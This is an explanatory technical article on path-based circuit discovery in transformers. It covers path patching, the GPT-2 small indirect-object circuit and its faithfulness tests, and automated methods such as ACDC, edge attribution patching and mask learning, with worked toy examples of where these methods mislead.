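# Path-based circuit discovery in neural networks and its blind spots

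## How a circuit is traced from input to output

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Nearly every part of a language model is active on any prompt, but only some of that activity contributes to a given behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers look for the few components and connections that do contribute, and claim that this subset of the network, called a circuit, carries out the behaviour. They traced the first circuits in language models by hand and later wrote algorithms for the search. Most of these methods measure or estimate how much the output changes when they intervene on a connection somewhere between input and output.

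### The transformer as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the network keeps at every token position. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of feed-forward network), which transform each position separately. Each layer takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it. A final matrix then converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

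The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, so a layer near the top has direct access to the output of a layer near the bottom. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Anthropic, bases its analysis on this property. It also shows that the attention heads in a layer run independently and in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the circuit literature, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

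A head does two separable things. From the position it writes to, it computes a query vector; from each position it might read, a key vector. The dot products of query and keys, passed through a softmax (a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one), give the attention pattern A. The head also computes a value vector at each position, and these carry the content. Its output at position i is

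h(x)ᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices that extract the value and write the result. Queries and keys choose where to read, and values carry what the head reads there. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one in three ways: through its queries, its keys or its values. In the first two cases the earlier head changes which positions the later head reads from, and in the third it changes the content that the later head passes on.

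This structure can be represented as a graph. A node is any component treated as one unit, such as a head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron. An edge runs from one node to a later node whose input includes the first node's output, and a path is a chain of edges from the network's input to its output.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, work through the smallest interesting case, a network with two residual blocks f₀ and f₁. The first block adds f₀(x) to the input x. The second takes that sum as its input and adds its own result:

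G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input occurs four times on the right-hand side, once for each path. Numbering the occurrences separates them:

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Here x₀ goes straight to the output, x₁ passes through f₀ alone, x₂ through f₁ alone, and x₃ through both. When all four equal x, the function is the same as the original network. Changing one of them changes only what travels along its path.

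A path can go through each block or around it, so a network of N blocks has 2^N paths. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, 12 of attention and 12 MLPs, which makes about 16.8 million paths. If every head is its own node, a path can pass each attention block in 13 ways and each MLP in two, which raises the count to roughly 10^17. The same graph has only 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if a head's query, key and value inputs count separately. Distinguishing token positions would raise all these figures. No one can test the paths one at a time in a network of this size, so most methods work on edges and assemble paths from those that seem to matter.

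The formula with four inputs is not a sum of four separate terms, because x₂ and x₃ are both inside f₁. If f₁ is nonlinear, the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In an ordinary transformer, paths interact wherever they meet. Elhage and colleagues obtain a true sum over paths, but only for transformers without MLP layers and with the attention patterns fixed at recorded values.

### Ablation and activation patching

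The oldest way to find out whether a component matters is to ablate it by replacing its output with something uninformative. The simplest replacement is zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object of a sentence, points out that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing the head also removes. The paper found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set, such as which name a head is copying, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is copying a name. A third option, resampling, substitutes the component's actual output on another input.

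Citing earlier work, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods on faithfulness, the standard measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model.

Activation patching is resampling with a chosen second input. The experimenter writes a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a minimally different corrupted prompt that does not, then runs the model on both and stores the activations. The experimenter then reruns the model on one prompt, replaces a chosen activation with its stored value from the other, and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there.

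The choice of prompt pair determines which components a patching experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. Replacing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that represent the language of the prompt, but may miss those that recall the fact, because a component that behaves identically on both prompts shows no effect, however much the model's behaviour depends on it.

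The usual measure of the output is the logit difference, the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probabilities because components add to the residual stream and so contribute roughly additively to logits. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that merely damages the model can also raise the logit difference, because a corrupted run favours the wrong answer and the damage can lower that answer's score. This can look like a partial recovery.

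Patching works in two directions. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run, and a drop in performance shows that the patched activations were necessary to the behaviour on that run. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run, and a recovery shows that they were sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two often identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising finds the whole circuit, which consists of both embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted and restoring "Peace" alone leaves the head corrupted. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean output already contains the result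 of all the clean computation before it. A successful denoising experiment thus identifies a cross-section of the circuit, through which all the relevant information passes, and may miss everything upstream.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching of a component changes the input to everything downstream, so it measures the component's total effect. This total combines a direct effect, which reaches the output without passing through later components, and an indirect effect, which passes through them. Quite different arrangements can have the same total effect. Suppose that altering head A changes the output, and that a later head, B, takes input from A. A might matter only because B passes its signal on, or A might act on the output directly while B boosts or dampens the signal. Telling these cases apart requires intervening on a single connection.

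Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. It needs a sender (a head whose influence is in question) and a receiver, which may be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean input and on the corrupted input, and store all activations from both runs.
2. Begin a third run on the clean input. Replace the sender's output with its corrupted value, and hold every other head at its stored clean value, which closes the routes that lead through those heads.
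3. In that third run, compute what the receiver would now get as its value, and store it.
4. Begin a fourth run on the clean input. Leave the sender alone, give the receiver the stored value, and let the model recompute everything after it.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched clean run.

Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of inputs. Which paths count as direct depends on which components the experimenter holds fixed. In the third run, Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute, so their "direct" path from one head to another includes routes through the MLPs in between.

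In the two-block network, let f₀ double its input, and let f₁ subtract 2 from its input and return the result if it is positive, otherwise zero. On a clean input of 2, f₀ gives 4, f₁ receives 2 + 4 = 6 and gives 4, and the output is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. On a corrupted input of 0, the output is 0.

Here f₀ is the sender and the input of f₁ is the receiver. With f₀ corrupted, f₁ would receive 0 + 2 = 2 and return 0. In the fourth run, f₁ therefore contributes 0 while f₀ still adds its clean 4, so the output is 6. The indirect effect of f₀ is a drop of 4. The direct effect is also a drop of 4, because f₁ stays at 4 and only f₀'s own contribution to the final sum disappears. Ordinary patching of f₀ removes both contributions and lowers the output to 2, a total effect of 8.

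The same arithmetic works for all four paths from the input, in both directions:

| Path patched alone | Noising: output falls from 10 to | Denoising: output rises from 0 to |
|---|---|---|
| input → output | 8 | 2 |
| input → f₀ → output | 6 | 4 |
| input → f₁ → output | 8 | 0 |
| input → f₀ → f₁ → output | 6 | 2 |
| all four together | 0 | 10 |

The four separate drops add up to 12, although the output can fall by only 10, and the four separate gains add up to 8. The sums differ from 10 because two paths meet at f₁, where the threshold makes the effect of one depend on the other. Noising the path that runs through f₁ alone lowers the output by a fifth, but denoising it does nothing because its contribution by itself doesn't clear the threshold. A search that used only denoising and kept only paths that scored above zero would discard this one.

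Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Redwood Research generalised the technique from single connections to any set of paths. A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. The experimenter feeds the original input to those paths and a different input to all the others, then compares the output with that of the intact network. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change. Their score, the proportion explained, is one minus the ratio of the average remaining discrepancy to the discrepancy when every path gets the different input. In the example above, a hypothesis that includes every path except the one that passes through f₁ alone scores 80%.

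All the paths thought to be unimportant get the same substitute input, for two reasons. First, if three components compute the same quantity and a later one averages them, three different substitutes would give the later one a blend that no real input produces. Second, a shared substitute lets paths that cancel each other count as unimportant. If one path carries x and another roughly −x, patching either alone changes the output a lot, while patching both changes it almost not at all. Whether a path counts as important can therefore depend on which other paths the experimenter patches with it.

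One test of the method used induction, the tendency of a model that has seen "[A][B]" to predict B when A appears again. In the textbook account, a head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before, and a later induction head uses those records to find what followed A last time and copies it. In a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs, the paths in this account explained 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads contributed. Adding paths through other first-layer heads that mostly read their own position raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing the match to cover several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the induction heads also repeats certain earlier tokens whether or not the preceding token matches, and adding paths for this behaviour raised the figure to 73.5%. About a quarter of the effect remained unexplained, even though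 the model was very small and induction is perhaps the best understood behaviour in the field.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging whether a circuit found by a search is the right one, and the field still uses their vocabulary. Here, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference when only the named components run normally and the rest are ablated. M∖K is the model with the set K removed.

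Faithfulness measures whether the circuit alone performs like the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. This is the most common test and the easiest to pass. Because F is an average, a circuit that does too well on some prompts and too badly on others can appear accurate, a problem that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raise about this measure. The result also depends on which edges the test keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests that keep only the selected edges from tests that keep every outgoing edge of any node with a selected edge. The second kind is more common, and it lets the circuit use many connections that the search did not choose.

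A perfectly faithful circuit can still omit components that matter. If a model has two identical chains of components and either is enough to perform the task, a circuit containing only one of them is entirely faithful. The completeness criterion is meant to detect such omissions by requiring |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit. This means the circuit C and the model M should have similar performance F after the same components are removed from both.

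An important special case sets K equal to C, which removes the whole circuit from the model. If the model still performs the task, something outside the circuit can do it. This test exposes the omission in the two-chain example. It is convenient because it needs only one removal, but it is weaker than the full criterion. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a behaviour determined by a majority vote among identical components, where an incomplete circuit can pass this test but fail the full criterion. Suppose there are five voters and the proposed circuit contains three. The circuit is faithful, since its three voters form a majority even when the other two receive corrupted inputs. Removing all three from the model leaves two clean votes against three corrupted ones, so the behaviour fails, as it would if the circuit were complete. Revealing the missing pair requires a smaller removal.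 If one voter is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has two clean votes and fails, while the model has four and still succeeds.

Checking the full criterion takes a lot of computation, because a circuit of 20 nodes has over a million subsets. Researchers therefore test only a sample of subsets, which they choose at random, by removing whole groups of similar heads, or by a greedy search for the subset on which the circuit and the model differ most. A circuit that passes these tests may still fail on a subset they did not test.

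Minimality means that a circuit has no parts that do nothing. For every node v in the circuit C, there should be some set K of other circuit nodes such that removing v after K changes task performance F by a large amount, |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|. K is removed first because a component with a duplicate looks useless until the duplicate is gone.

Bayat Makou and colleagues observe that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. This may be partly because of how the circuits are found. Searches that score one edge or path at a time assume that anything that matters to a behaviour will measurably change the output when altered on its own. Elhage and colleagues tested a version of this assumption in 2021. They had set aside the paths in which one head's output passes through the values of another because each looked negligible, but they thought such paths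 might still "matter in aggregate", so they removed them all at once. The joint effect was also small in their two-layer model, but they warned that larger models might well be different.

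## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, traced by hand

Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. Three steps are enough to get this right: collect the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left. In 2022, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research used path patching to find which attention heads do something like this.

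The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with common first names, places and objects, each a single token long. Each template had two versions, one naming the subject first and the other naming the indirect object first. The corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, nothing indicates which name is the right answer, but the sentence is still grammatical and the next word should still be a name.

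The measure was the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, a gap that makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. The measure does not include any other word in the vocabulary, and the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

### Backwards from the output

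Wang and colleagues started at the logits. For each head, they patched the direct path to the logits from the head's output at the final word, "to", and recorded the change in the average logit difference. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both numbered from zero) lowered the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so in a normal run these two heads shift the logits away from the right answer.

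Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so each step of the search needed other experiments. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit. Another test computed what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. For these three heads, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. "Interpretability in the Wild" calls them name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they read, so the paper calls them "negative name movers". It speculates that they hedge the model's predictions, since a confident wrong prediction sharply increases the training loss.

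A name mover copies whatever name it attends to, so its choice between "Mary" and "John" must come from its attention pattern, which depends on queries and keys. Wang and colleagues set the keys aside because they judged that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much information about the task. They patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries at the final word. The logit difference fell when they patched the path from any of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10). Patching all four together made the name movers attend less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". In a normal run, then, these heads reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, so the researchers named them S-inhibition heads.

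The S-inhibition heads read mostly from the second "John". What they pass on could be the name itself or the location of its earlier occurrence. To separate the two, the authors ran the model on altered prompts and copied the four heads' outputs from those runs into the normal one. Putting random names in the same places preserved the information about location and made the information about the name irrelevant. Swapping "Mary" with the first "John" preserved the name and reversed the location. The logit differences were as follows:

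| Name information | Original location | Reversed location |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the location is enough to give "John" the higher logit, while reversing the name only halves the logit difference. Wang and colleagues approximate the whole table by 2.31 × location + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 if the information is original and −1 if it is reversed, and a random name counts as 0. The average error is about 7% of the baseline. The location seems to be relative, since lengthening the start of the sentence without changing the distance between the two Johns made no difference.

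The S-inhibition heads pass on the location of the first "John" without attending to it, so some earlier head must have left that information at the second "John". To find it, "Interpretability in the Wild" patched the path from each head at the second "John" to the S-inhibition heads' values, and four heads stood out. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, called duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". Induction heads normally copy that word, here "and", but in this circuit their output indicates the position of the earlier "John". The paper does not explain how. Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys instead of their values added three heads with more diffuse attention, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9.

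Induction heads rely on earlier heads that record the preceding token, so the last step was to patch the path from each head to the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John". Two heads, 2.2 and 4.11, had a sizeable effect, and both attend mainly to the preceding token.

| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record "John" at the word that follows it |
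| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Mark the same repeat by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the mark to the final word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
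| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when an experimenter removes the name movers |

That makes 26 heads, although Wang and colleagues give 28 in the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that published the paper. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), and every head in the circuit they recovered was on this list.

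### The authors' own tests

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads at their assigned token positions and replaced every other head's output with its average over corrupted prompts. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance.

That figure is less informative than it looks. "Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a "naive" circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers or the three diffuse heads, and its gap is only 0.1, so by this measure half the circuit does slightly better than the whole. A higher logit difference also doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to the model. Removing both negative name movers from the full circuit raises the difference to 4.07, well above the model's 3.56.

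The completeness tests only partly distinguished the 26-head circuit from the naive one. Removing random sets of heads, or one whole class at a time, left the 26-head circuit's logit difference close to the model's, while the naive circuit's fell far below it. However, a greedy search found sets whose removal made the 26-head circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the naive circuit did about equally badly. So the model contains something relevant to the task that the 26-head circuit lacks. It is hard to tell what that is from the sets, because they mix classes of heads. One, for example, consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

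Every head met the minimality criterion, but some only barely. Removing duplicate token head 0.1 after the other two heads in its class lowered the circuit's score by 1.30, over a third of the original logit difference. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the change was 0.04, about 1%. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the score by 0.20. It still met the criterion, which depends only on the size of the change.

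The criteria also have problems. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post by Arcuschin and a co-author, points out that some incomplete circuits become complete when one removes components from them. Suppose one component suppresses the right answer and another cancels the suppression. A circuit that contains only the canceller is incomplete, because removing the canceller from the model leaves the suppressor unopposed. Dropping the canceller from the circuit can make the circuit complete, because the test then no longer removes the canceller from the model.

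The tracing also led to a correct prediction, which is better evidence that it got something right. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. On these prompts the logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. With an extra mention of John instead of Mary, it did so only 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit doesn't cover.

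### What the choice of method settled in advance

Several features of the circuit follow from the design of the search. The corrupted prompts still call for a name, so components that make the model expect a name behave the same on both kinds of prompt and stay out of the circuit. The metric compares the logits of two names, so a head that raised both equally would not change it. The cut-off for backup heads was a direct effect of 2%, which "Interpretability in the Wild" describes as arbitrary.

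The decision to trace only attention heads probably matters most. Attention moves names from one position to another, and the study left all the MLP layers running. Yet removing the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any one of the later MLP layers does little, but removing all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads cannot do the task without the MLPs, and the study doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

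The circuit found depends on the settings used. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) ran an automated version of path patching on the same task and model. They applied a fixed statistical rule to decide which heads to include and used corrupted activations instead of averages. Their circuit has 21 heads and recovers 96.95% of the logit difference.

### How far the faithfulness score moves

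Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept Wang and colleagues' circuit but changed the test. The original test removed heads, although the hypothesis was about connections, so a previous token head could still feed a name mover directly even though the circuit has no such edge. When Miller and colleagues removed every edge outside the circuit, the score rose. They put the average at close to 150% in their blog post of the same title, which means the isolated circuit separates the two names about one and a half times as strongly as the whole model does. This version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. Had they run it, they might have had much less confidence in the circuit or chosen different edges.

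Smaller changes also affected the score. Substituting activations from individual corrupted prompts gave lower scores than substituting averages, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Ablating at every token position also gave lower scores than ablating at the positions the circuit specifies. Prompts that name the subject first scored higher than prompts that name the indirect object first. The score also rose with the number of corrupted prompts in the average, and the blog post reports that about four were enough to reproduce the published 87%. It attributes this rise to the fact that an average over very few prompts still favours particular wrong names, whereas an average over many only erases information.

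The circuit's score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. This second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

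Miller and colleagues also found that a good average hid poor matches on single prompts, a problem Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had raised. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored above 10,000%. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree most, and found that this circuit fails to match the model even on ordinary prompts from the original task.

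Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, Miller and colleagues say that a circuit defined by edges and token positions needs to be tested at that level. But the choice of replacement value changes what the circuit has to do. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the share of characters so far that are x's. One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. Replacing it with zero removes the position information, so the circuit does need it. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task. Similarly, zero ablation would suit someone who wanted the indirect-object circuit to include the decision to output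 a name at all.

The 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the particular test used. The roles of the main heads are better supported, because the evidence for them includes attention patterns, copying scores and the experiments with names and locations. There is weaker evidence that these heads, connected in this way, are the whole mechanism.

### Why the circuit is still a test case

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and was already an old model when Wang and colleagues analyzed it. Researchers still use the circuit mainly because they have so few others to check a new method against. *CircuitKIT*, the toolkit by Seth and colleagues, compares the heads that six search algorithms select with the published classes to see whether an algorithm finds the right components or merely a set that scores well. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, needed a circuit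 whose main and backup heads had both been documented. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) had tested its theory on components its own authors picked, and used this circuit because other people had already assigned the roles. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) starts from the published heads and examines whether circuits also account for a model's mistakes.

The task is also convenient because the answer is one token, the templates are easy to vary, and the model sometimes fails. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below the 99.3% of the original study, which counted a prompt as correct whenever the right name scored higher than the wrong one. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) benefited from five more models of the same design, which Stanford researchers had trained from different random seeds.

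Because this circuit is well known, an AI agent asked to find it may remember it rather than discover it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5 describing the circuit from memory, with several of the right head classes, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic. A method that succeeds on GPT-2 small also may not succeed on a larger model. Andersen and colleagues' procedure returned 21 heads in GPT-2 small but 193 for the same task in GPT-2 large, more than a quarter of that model's heads.

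## Automatic search over connections

Wang and colleagues had to decide at each step which head to patch next and which of its inputs to follow. Search algorithms automate these choices. Like manual patching, they start with pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a measure of the output, and they return a list of edges. They differ mainly in how they measure an edge's importance. Some remove the edge and run the model, some estimate its effect from gradients, and others train a mask over all the edges together.

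### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, begins with the complete graph and works from the output back to the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn and replaces what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted run. It then measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph. The KL divergence expresses how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. If G is the full model, H the current graph and H′ the same graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

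D_KL(G ‖ H′) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Working backwards saves effort, because a node that has lost all its outgoing edges cannot affect the output, and neither can anything that feeds only into that node.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can change the result. In the earlier two-block network, f₀ doubles its input, and f₁ subtracts 2 and returns whatever is left above zero, so a clean input of 2 gives 10. We use the distance between outputs in place of the KL divergence and set τ to 3. Two edges enter f₁, one from the input and one from f₀. If ACDC tests the edge from f₀ first, the output falls by 4 and the edge stays. If it tests the edge from the input first, the output falls by only 2, so ACDC removes that edge. But f₁ now receives less, so corrupting the edge from f₀ lowers the output by only another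 2, and ACDC removes that edge too. Conmy and colleagues tested parents from later layers first, and report one case in which the order affected their results.

The method runs the model about once per edge for each prompt pair, or some 32,000 times per pair for GPT-2 small. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that this is worse for larger models, which have more edges and need more compute per run.

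ACDC kept 68 edges in GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a later year. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the published circuit. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuit poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but perfectly at any threshold when it used zeros. It found the indirect-object circuit less well when it used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence. It also drops inputs at OR gates, where either of two inputs is enough.

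### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), an idea of Neel Nanda's, replaces the separate runs with a linear estimate. For an edge from node u to node v, the change in the metric M from corrupting the edge is approximately

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the clean and corrupted outputs of u. The gradient ∇ᵥM is the rate at which M changes with the input of v, taken on the clean run. Because a node's input is a sum, a given change has the same effect whichever edge it arrives by. One gradient per receiving node therefore serves every edge that enters it, and a single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, supplies the gradients for all nodes. The whole graph costs two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass.

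In the two-block network, f₁ is above its threshold on the clean input, so the gradient at its input is 1. EAP estimates the effect of corrupting the edge from f₀ as −4 and the edge from the input as −2. Each estimate is exact, but their sum is −6, while corrupting both edges lowers the output by only 4 because f₁ cannot go below zero.

The estimate fails where the gradient is taken on a flat stretch. On the corrupted input, f₁ is below its threshold and its gradient is 0. An estimate made from there gives the edge from f₀ no effect at all, when restoring the edge would in fact raise the output by 2. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, deal with this by borrowing integrated gradients, a technique for finding out which input tokens matter. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and averages the gradient over the blends:

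(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)),  k = 1, …, m

Here z and z′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. The method takes roughly m times as long as EAP, and Hanna and colleagues find m = 5 sufficient. It can also use the KL divergence as the measure. EAP cannot, because it takes its gradient on the clean prompt, where the model's divergence from itself is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

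With m = 5, the blended inputs in the two-block network are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and f₁ receives three times each of these. f₁ is below its threshold for the first input and above it for the other four, so the average gradient is 0.8. The edge from f₀ therefore scores −3.2, which is further from its true solo effect of −4 than EAP's estimate was. With many more steps, the average gradient approaches ⅔ and the scores of the two edges into f₁ approach −2.67 and −1.33, which add up to −4, the effect of corrupting both edges. In this small case, EAP-IG divides a joint effect between the edges that share it instead of measuring each edge's solo effect.

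That may help explain what Hanna and colleagues found when they compared EAP, EAP-IG and real patching of each edge on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's estimates of the patching effects were not consistently more accurate than EAP's. But its scores correlated better with those effects (above 0.8 on every task) and matched patching more closely on the 50 or so most important edges. Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. When the model had to match a verb to its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges.

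Real patching did not always produce the best circuits either. On the indirect-object task, its circuits soon passed 80% of the model's performance, while both gradient methods, using the logit difference as the measure, stalled at about 60%. But on a task of naming the category a word belongs to, EAP-IG with the KL divergence matched the full model at 2,000 edges, and every circuit built from real patching scores fell well short. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have left out heads that work against the right answer. Even so, measuring each edge's separate effect perfectly does not guarantee finding the best set of edges.

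Turning scores into a circuit can introduce further errors. The simplest rule keeps the n edges with the largest scores, but these may not connect the input to the output. On the verb task, many of the heads that EAP chose had no incoming edge in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues prune such heads because everything they receive is corrupted, and at 100 and 200 edges this pruning left an empty circuit. EAP had scored one crucial edge too low, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. A greedy search avoids some of these failures by starting at the output and adding only edges that lead to a node already in the circuit.

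EAP-IG is still in common use. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the distinction between living and non-living things, and scores each group of related edges by adding up their absolute scores.

### Learning a mask

Another family of methods treats the choice of edges as a training problem. Every edge gets a number m between 0 and 1, and each node receives a blend of clean and corrupted signals:

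input to v = Σᵤ [mᵤᵥ zᵤ + (1 − mᵤᵥ) z′ᵤ]

Gradient descent can find a circuit by learning a mask over a model's components or edges while the model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the mask to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the mask values towards zero. The method then rounds each value to 0 or 1, and the components or edges with a 1 form the circuit. Subnetwork probing, an older method that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC, masks components. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to edges.

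Training changes all the mask values together, so it can account for combinations of edges, which scoring each edge separately cannot. But every training step requires a forward and a backward pass. Bhaskar and colleagues say that EAP is faster on small datasets, and they needed 32 H100 processors for CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. They suggest running EAP first to narrow the search. The circuits for large models can still have hundreds of edges, which is a lot for a person to interpret.

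### Flat stretches in attention and along the path

Attention is especially prone to flat gradients because of the softmax. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the first has a score 6 higher than the second. The first position then gets 0.998 of the attention. If corrupting its key lowers its score to 2 below the second's, its share falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the softmax is almost flat at the clean run's scores, so a linear estimate from the gradient there gives a drop of only 0.02.

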